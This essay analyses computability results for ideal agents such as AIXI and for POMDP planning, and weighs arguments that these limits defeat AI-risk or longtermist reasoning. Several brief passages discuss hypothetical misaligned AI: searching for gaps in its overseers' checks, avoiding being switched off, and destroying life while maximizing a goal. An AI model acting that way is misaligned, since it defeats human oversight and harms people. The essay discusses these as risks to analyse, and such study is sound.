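Leike and Hutter measure incomputability with the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts questions by the quantifiers they need in front of a condition that a computer can check. A question is in Σ⁰₁ if it has the form "is there a k such that …?" The halting problem is an example, with k as the number of steps before the program stops. Questions in Π⁰₁ have the form "is it true for every k that …?" Questions at the next level have two alternating quantifiers. Whether a program halts on every input is in Π⁰₂, because for every input there must be a number of steps after which the program stops. Questions in Σ⁰₂ have the quantifiers in the opposite order. A question is in Δ⁰ₙ if it is in both Σ⁰ₙ and Π⁰ₙ, and Δ⁰₁ contains exactly the decidable questions. A problem is hard for a class if every question in the class reduces to it.

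Problems in Δ⁰₂ are limit computable, meaning that an algorithm can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. For the halting problem, the algorithm guesses "no", runs the program, and switches to "yes" if the program stops. It switches at most once, but while the guess is "no", nobody knows whether it is final. Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary computer could approximate it.

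The journal version, Leike and Hutter (2017), *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, gives the following results. AINU is an intermediate agent that knows which environment it is in, but the environment's probabilities can only be approximated from below.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIMU | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₁ (computable) |
| AINU | Δ⁰₃, and Π⁰₂-hard in some environment | Δ⁰₂, and Σ⁰₁-hard in some environment |
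| AIXI | Δ⁰₃, and Σ⁰₁-hard for some universal machine | Δ⁰₂, and Σ⁰₁-hard for some universal machine |

The universal machine is the programming language in which one measures the length of programs, and AIXI's weights depend on it.

AIMU is the discounted planner in a more general class of worlds, and cutting off the tail gives it a computable ε-optimal policy. For all three agents, exact optimality is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy than ε-optimality, because actions can tie. We can show that one action is better than another by finding a single degree of precision at which they differ, but showing that they are equal requires checking every degree of precision, which adds a quantifier.

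### Why AIXI is harder than planning

AIXI remains incomputable after the tail is cut off, because the remaining calculation, though finite, uses numbers that come from ξ. The value of an action is a fraction whose denominator contains the probability of the history so far. A program can approximate the numerator and the denominator from below, but as both approximations rise, the fraction may rise or fall, so its current value does not bound the error.

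Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is incomputable for every universal machine, using an environment in which planning is trivial. Suppose some program computed AIXI's actions. Consider an environment that runs this program alongside the agent and gives a reward of 0 while the agent's actions match the program's output, then a reward of 1 forever once they differ. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight w in the mixture, and AIXI's observations there never lower that weight. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour, so the value it expects approaches 0 and eventually falls below w. But on a scale where a reward of 1 forever has value 1, deviating from the program's output is worth at least w. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

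Approximately optimal behavior can also be incomputable. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine that gives a large weight to one special environment. In this environment, the agent receives a series of signals, each corresponding to a program. After a signal, one action gives a reward of 1/2 at every later step. The other gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. The values of the two actions differ by at least 1/8, so an agent that is ε-optimal for ε = 1/9 has to choose correctly, and its choices solve the halting problem.

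Discounting does not help here, because the computation takes place somewhere else. In a POMDP, the two-counter machine's run unfolds inside the world, symbol by symbol, and the reward has lost nearly all its value by the time the run has been checked. In AIXI's class of environments, a program may compute for any length of time before it produces the next percept, and rewards are not discounted for that time. The large stakes that discounting removes from planning therefore remain in the environments that AIXI has to consider. Leike and Hutter proved this only for a specially built universal machine and left open whether it holds for all universal machines.

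### How much of the difficulty is ties

The Π⁰₂ bound for AINU, seemingly the most severe result in the table, depends entirely on a rule for breaking ties. Leike and Hutter construct an environment for this bound in which the agent chooses between two actions, α and β. Action β leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. Action α does equally well if a certain Π⁰₂ statement is true, and worse otherwise. Leike and Hutter require the agent to take α in a tie, so its choice reveals whether the statement is true. An agent that always took β would be exactly optimal without computing anything.

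The table does not establish that AIXI is not limit computable, although both papers' abstracts state this as a result. The bound for exact AIXI is Σ⁰₁-hardness, and a Σ⁰₁-hard problem can be limit computable, as the halting problem is. The claim does hold for some universal mixtures under Hutter's original definition of value, for which even ε-optimal AIXI is Π⁰₂-hard. That definition counts only the rewards in futures that never end. An agent that follows it would choose a tiny reward after which the world goes on forever with no further rewards over a reward of 1 after which the world ends. The table uses the recursive definition that Leike and Hutter recommend, which counts all rewards.

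With the recursive definition, ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable, so for every history some algorithm eventually settles on a nearly optimal action. The discounted planner has a much stronger guarantee, since planning 688 steps ahead is known to bring it within 0.1 of the optimum. An algorithm for AIXI can be stopped at any time to give an answer, but there is no way to tell how good that answer is. For the specially built universal machine, there is not even a computable bound on the time needed to settle, since such a bound would make the policy computable.

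Even exact AIXI is optimal only relative to its weights, and it may explore too little to discover the rewards available in its actual environment. Weak asymptotic optimality is a more objective standard. It requires the agent's average shortfall from the optimal value to shrink to zero over time in every environment of a given class. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp meets this standard for all computable random environments, under suitable discounting. It explores for a stretch whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold, and otherwise acts as AIXI would. Leike and Hutter replaced both parts with nearly optimal versions whose errors shrink over time. The resulting agent is limit computable and still weakly asymptotically optimal, so this guarantee doesn't require resolving exact ties.

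## The theorem as an argument about AI risk

Discussions of AI risk often feature an agent that pursues its goal as well as anything could. No algorithm can do this in every problem with hidden state and no fixed end, which suggests a quick way to dismiss the danger:

1. An ideal agent exactly maximizes expected value over an open-ended future that it only partly observes.
2. No algorithm does this in general.
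3. Every AI is an algorithm.
4. So no AI is an ideal agent.
5. Arguments about AI risk need an ideal agent.
6. So those arguments fail.

This argument is a reconstruction. Madani and colleagues proved its mathematical step, and AIXI is the best-known version of the ideal. But few writers in this debate use the theorem explicitly, and none of the writers discussed below defends the claim that arguments about risk need an ideal agent. The fullest recent use is in *Everybody Wants to Rule the Future*, an essay that the venture capitalist E. G. Blee-Goldman published on the forum LessWrong in February 2026. It argues for a different conclusion, that nobody can guarantee a correct ranking of projects meant to improve the far future, including work on AI safety.

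### One agent, many problems

Even the conclusion that "no AI is an ideal agent" follows from the theorem only if an ideal agent is defined as one that would choose optimally in every POMDP. The theorem excludes only an algorithm that does this. An AI acts in one world, and if some first action is best there, a program that always prints that action chooses correctly.

A defender of the argument could answer that an agent faces many problems even in one world, because its beliefs keep changing. Rote's undecidability result for a seven-state automaton supports this, since only the starting belief varies. But the result depends on exact comparisons with a threshold, and an agent that misjudges a close comparison may lose almost nothing.

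The premise that every AI is an algorithm is fairly safe. Using random numbers would not exempt an AI from the theorem, because if a randomized program always stopped and was right with probability above 2/3, an ordinary program could work through all its possible coin tosses and take the more probable answer. But if a computer could in principle simulate a brain, the theorem applies to people too. People can be dangerous without being able to solve every POMDP, so the theorem does not show that AI is harmless.

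### Questions that an algorithm can decide

Whether a real planning problem belongs to an undecidable class depends on the question asked and the policies allowed. In *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013) considered policies with finite memory, on the grounds that nobody can build any other kind. Their objectives apply to the whole infinite future and include avoiding certain states forever or returning to a state infinitely often.

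They found that an algorithm can decide whether some finite-memory policy achieves such an objective with probability 1. The problem is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists. The proof gives an exponential bound on the memory that a successful policy needs, so the search can stop at that bound. Whether a finite-memory policy can achieve the objective with probability above a threshold such as 99% remains undecidable, because the emptiness proof uses only finite words, and a finite-memory policy can produce any of them. An algorithm can therefore always determine whether a finite-memory policy can avoid a catastrophe with probability 1, but no algorithm can always determine whether one can keep the probability of catastrophe below 1%.

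Fixing the amount of memory in advance makes more questions decidable. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, compare three questions about reaching a goal:

| Question | Any policy | Fixed amount of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Can some policy succeed with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| Can policies come arbitrarily close to probability 1? | Undecidable | NP-complete |
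| Can some policy reach a given probability between 0 and 1? | Undecidable | ETR-complete |

ETR, the existential theory of the reals, is the decidable problem of determining whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The threshold question for policies with a fixed number of memory states reduces to ETR because a finite list of probabilities describes such a policy, and the policy's chance of success is a ratio of polynomials in those probabilities.

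The middle question was the new one, and Asadi and colleagues use a small blind problem to show how it differs from the first. An agent starts unready and may become ready each time it waits. Committing succeeds if the agent is ready and otherwise fails permanently. Suppose each wait has an even chance of making it ready. Ten waits followed by a commitment succeed with probability 1,023/1,024, and more waits raise that probability, but no policy reaches 1. The agent doesn't need to count its waits to do well. If it commits with probability 0.01 at each step and otherwise waits, it succeeds with probability 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98.

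Any real AI runs on hardware with limited memory, so finding the best policy it could carry out is a decidable problem. Decidability is little practical help, since 1,000 bits of memory already allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ memory states, and finding the best policy could take a far larger computer than carrying it out. Still, the undecidable problem concerns agents with unlimited memory, which neither AI developers nor their critics expect to exist.

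### Hard cases and ordinary cases

A problem can be undecidable even if only some of its cases are hard. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk make this point about their own hardness results in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They note that existing algorithms are both fast and close to optimal on many problems, and that their results rule out only a guarantee that covers every problem. One of their examples is a standard maze in which an agent with a single bit of memory can act optimally. Similarly, freight companies schedule their trucks every day, although the general scheduling problem is NP-hard.

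The hard cases in Condon and Lipton's proof also need exact probabilities. Suppose the red coin in their counting test comes up heads 50.1% of the time instead of 50%. For two counts of 1,000, the automaton flips the red and blue coins 2,000 times each. The two coins should be equally likely to come up heads on all 2,000 flips, but the red coin is now (0.501/0.5)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 54, times as likely to do so. The automaton would start to reject genuine runs. The proof would therefore need changes to cover slightly uncertain probabilities, though planning may still be undecidable in that case.

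Blee-Goldman suggests a reason why AI safety might nevertheless be a hard case. A misaligned AI would be an optimizer searching for gaps in the procedure people use to check it, so the problems people face would not be a random sample. This is a serious objection to relying on average performance. But the AI would have limited time and memory too. And to exploit a gap, it only has to find something its overseers missed, which also happens in decidable problems.

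### Danger without optimality

The weakest premise is that arguments about risk need an ideal agent. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) quotes Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". This definition compares a superintelligence with people, who do not plan optimally either. The paper also recounts Bostrom's example of a machine that is given the task of maximizing happiness and destroys all life to run fast simulations of happy thoughts. A machine that chose the tenth-best plan by the same measure could do just as much harm.

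An intruder in a computer network sees only part of the network's state. Yet *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled compromised AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run.

The theorem does mean that anyone who predicts an AI's behavior from what an optimal agent would do has to show that nearly optimal agents would do the same. They might act differently when another action is almost as good as the optimal one. But when the prediction concerns actions that make a large difference to the agent's reward, such as avoiding being switched off before it finishes its task, assuming near-optimality will usually support the prediction as well as assuming optimality does.

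### Kinney's argument from NP-hardness

Computational limits have also been used to argue against people who want to reduce such risks. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and its defenders often support it by comparing expected values. In 2022 the philosopher David Kinney argued in "Longtermism and Computational Complexity" that these comparisons cannot guide action, because nobody has the computing power to make them. He represented beliefs about the future as a Bayesian network, a graph of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Calculating probabilities in such networks is NP-hard.

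Kinney also relied on a principle called Don't Prevent Impossible Harms. Following it requires knowing whether a harm has any chance of happening, and even that is NP-hard in a large network. Sampling can estimate an event's probability to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, from fewer than 19,000 simulated histories, however large the network is. But an event with a one-in-a-million chance will probably not occur in any of them, so it will look impossible. Estimating a probability given evidence also requires discarding every simulated history that conflicts with the evidence, which may be nearly all of them.

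One reader replied that no forecaster uses such a model. The reader argued that anyone who calculates a probability from a model must be using a simple one, and that NP-hardness has no bearing on whether simple models predict well, which is what matters. Kinney answered that people do manage difficult inferences in systems they understand, as when a tennis player anticipates what will follow a return of serve, but that a stated probability of catastrophe may contradict the forecaster's other beliefs. The reader seems right that the hardness of the full model is no evidence that a simple one is inaccurate, though it does mean that nobody can check the simple model against the full one.

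Kinney also described what seemed the best solution for longtermists. They could assign every event a positive probability, put an upper limit on how bad any event can be, and run enough simulations to get a small margin of error. The upper limit keeps them from devoting more and more resources to less and less likely catastrophes.

### From a threshold to a choice between interventions

Blee-Goldman grants longtermists everything that Kinney denies them, but argues that even if a genie gave them the right probabilities for every possible future, they would still have to work out what to do. Amanda Askell and Sven Neth had mentioned this difficulty in a footnote to "Longtermist Myopia", citing Madani, Hanks and Condon for the claim that finding an optimal policy over an infinite horizon is undecidable. Blee-Goldman credits the footnote with suggesting POMDPs as a model and builds the essay's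 whole argument on it.

In this model, an intervention is a restriction on policies. Funding a project now fixes the first action, and the agent may then continue in the best possible way. The value of intervention I in a POMDP M is therefore the least upper bound of what policies consistent with I can achieve:

V\*(M; I) = sup over π in Π(I) of E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]

where Π(I) is the set of those policies. To say that intervention A is better than B is to say that V\*(M; A) > V\*(M; B).

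One might hope that ranking two interventions is easier than calculating how good they are. Blee-Goldman shows that it isn't, with a reduction that the author calls "very standard". Take any POMDP M and any threshold r, and give the agent an initial choice. If it enters, it receives nothing for one step and then faces M. If it plays safe, it receives nothing for one step and then r(1 − γ) at every later step. The two options are worth

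- entering: γ · V\*(M)
- playing safe: γ · r(1 − γ) · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = γr

Entering is better exactly when V\*(M) > r. For example, if γ = 0.99 and r = 50, the safe option gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and ranking the two options requires deciding whether V\*(M) > 50. An algorithm that could rank any two interventions would solve the threshold problem, so no such algorithm exists.

The reduction is correct but too weak to support the essay's argument. It uses a discount factor below 1, so a long enough calculation settles every ranking except an exact tie. In the example, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, planning 688 steps ahead would reveal an advantage as small as 1 point out of a possible 100. Longtermists typically claim that their preferred projects are better by enormous margins. With discounting, an algorithm can in principle confirm any such margin, but in practice the search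 is too large.

The essay also states that the results hold without discounting. The theorem does, but this reduction fails when γ = 1 because the safe option then gives a reward of r(1 − γ) = 0 at every step. The reduction works again if the safe option gives r once and nothing afterwards, or r at every step if rewards are judged by their long-run average. The undiscounted version is much stronger than the original, since the wide gap in Condon and Lipton's construction makes even a rough ranking uncomputable, for example between entering a planning problem and tossing a coin.

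How much this matters to longtermists depends on why they might discount future welfare. Many reject discounting welfare merely because it comes later, but they can still multiply it by the probability that anyone survives to enjoy it. If the annual risk of extinction is at least one in a thousand, whatever anyone does, multiplying by that probability has the same effect as an annual discount factor of at most 0.999, and approximate planning is computable. If some policy could bring the risk close to zero, as many longtermists hope, the discount factor has no such bound.

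### What approximation can and cannot guarantee

Blee-Goldman expects longtermists to fall back on approximately optimal policies, and uses results from Lusena and colleagues to argue against this. If policies may depend only on the latest observation, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a given fraction of the best such policy unless P = NP. For blind problems with average reward and policies that vary over time, no algorithm, however slow, can guarantee a good approximation.

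The blind problem allows a larger set of policies than the one before it and changes what counts as success, so it is not a special case of that problem, although the essay presents these as ever narrower cases. An average over an infinite future is unaffected by anything in the first million years, so a plan can be arbitrarily long without lowering the average, as the undecidability proof requires. Delay does matter to an agent that adds up discounted welfare.

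How error is measured also matters. Lusena and colleagues measure it as a fraction of the optimal value. By that standard, approximation is uncomputable even with discounting, because an algorithm would have to distinguish a problem worth nothing from one worth a tiny positive amount. The algorithm can ignore that difference if error is measured as an absolute amount of welfare, which seems the better measure for deciding how to spend a fixed budget.

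The essay also objects to relying on heuristics, methods that tend to work well but come without guarantees. Blee-Goldman argues that if a heuristic scores intervention A above B, the difference reflects the heuristic and not the interventions, unless the scores are known to be close to the optimal values. That is true of scores alone, but we can rank A above B without knowing either optimal value if a lower bound for A exceeds an upper bound for B. Suppose one known plan for A is worth 60, while even an agent that could see every hidden state would get no more than 40 from B. Then A is better, though nobody knows the best plan for either. It is fair to ask longtermists for such bounds, and for most of their comparisons nobody has produced any.

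### Does the instability end?

David Johnston, replying to the essay on LessWrong, questioned whether longtermists face an infinite-horizon problem at all. In a common longtermist picture, the world goes through a period of instability, perhaps around the present, and then settles into a lasting state. Johnston suggested that planning for this should be no harder than planning until the world becomes stable. Johnston accepted that problems could arise if the best outcomes lay in the unstable regimes, but wanted to see the mathematics and plausible examples.

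Blee-Goldman answered that an expected duration is not a deadline. Unlike a program that runs for ten years, one that runs until AI is aligned has no fixed end, because when it stops depends on what people do. The theorem shows that whether some policy reaches a good final state with sufficient probability is undecidable.

This is right about exact answers, but an expected duration can be enough for approximate ones. Suppose that from every state and under every policy, the expected time for the world to settle is at most 10 years. The chance that it remains unsettled after 20 years is at most 1/2, since otherwise the expected time would exceed 10 years. After 40 years it is at most 1/4, and after 140 years at most 1/128. If final outcomes are worth between 0 and 1, the best plan for the first 140 years is within 0.01 of the optimum. The argument fails if some policy can prolong the instability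 indefinitely, as with the agent that can always wait once more before it commits. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the instability will end whatever people do, and neither Johnston nor Blee-Goldman offers evidence on that.

In one of two further replies, Blee-Goldman argued that cutting the horizon off at ten years only moves the problem, because the planner must then estimate how good each state is at the cutoff. Blee-Goldman added that a heuristic estimate would favor premature stability, even under totalitarianism, over continued uncertainty. The argument about the cutoff holds if much still depends on later decisions. The claim about heuristics is a guess, and a heuristic that overvalued open possibilities would err in the other direction.

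The other reply used Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial property of what the program computes. If a good future contains powerful AI systems, people could not always verify that they had reached it. But a planner that maximizes expected value needs only the probability that the state is good, which Bayes' rule provides in a finite POMDP with a known model. The objection applies only if arbitrary programs replace the finite, fully known model that the essay assumes at the start.

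Verification also has impossibility theorems. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm humans. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) shows that a system accepted as never making false claims cannot solve some problems that people can provably solve. Both results limit what overseers can guarantee, but not how well an unverified AI can plan.

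### How far the argument reaches

Johnston also replied that partial observability is the norm in real life, so the results would seem to undermine almost any realistic justification based on expected value. Johnston then asked what would provide a better public justification than longtermism. Blee-Goldman admitted having no answer, but still thought it sensible to distribute malaria nets.

The essay's own model makes that exception hard to defend. Handing out nets is also a first action, followed by the best possible continuation through the same open-ended future, so ranking it against the alternatives by total value is just as undecidable. The two cases differ in what their supporters claim. Someone who says that nets will save more lives than another program over the next ten years has chosen a finite horizon, and an algorithm can settle the comparison, given a model. A longtermist cannot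 choose a finite horizon without giving up the far-future value on which the case depends. Longtermists therefore have more to justify than other people who use expected values, but they can do so by showing that their ranking holds by a wide margin in a model whose distant future they can bound.
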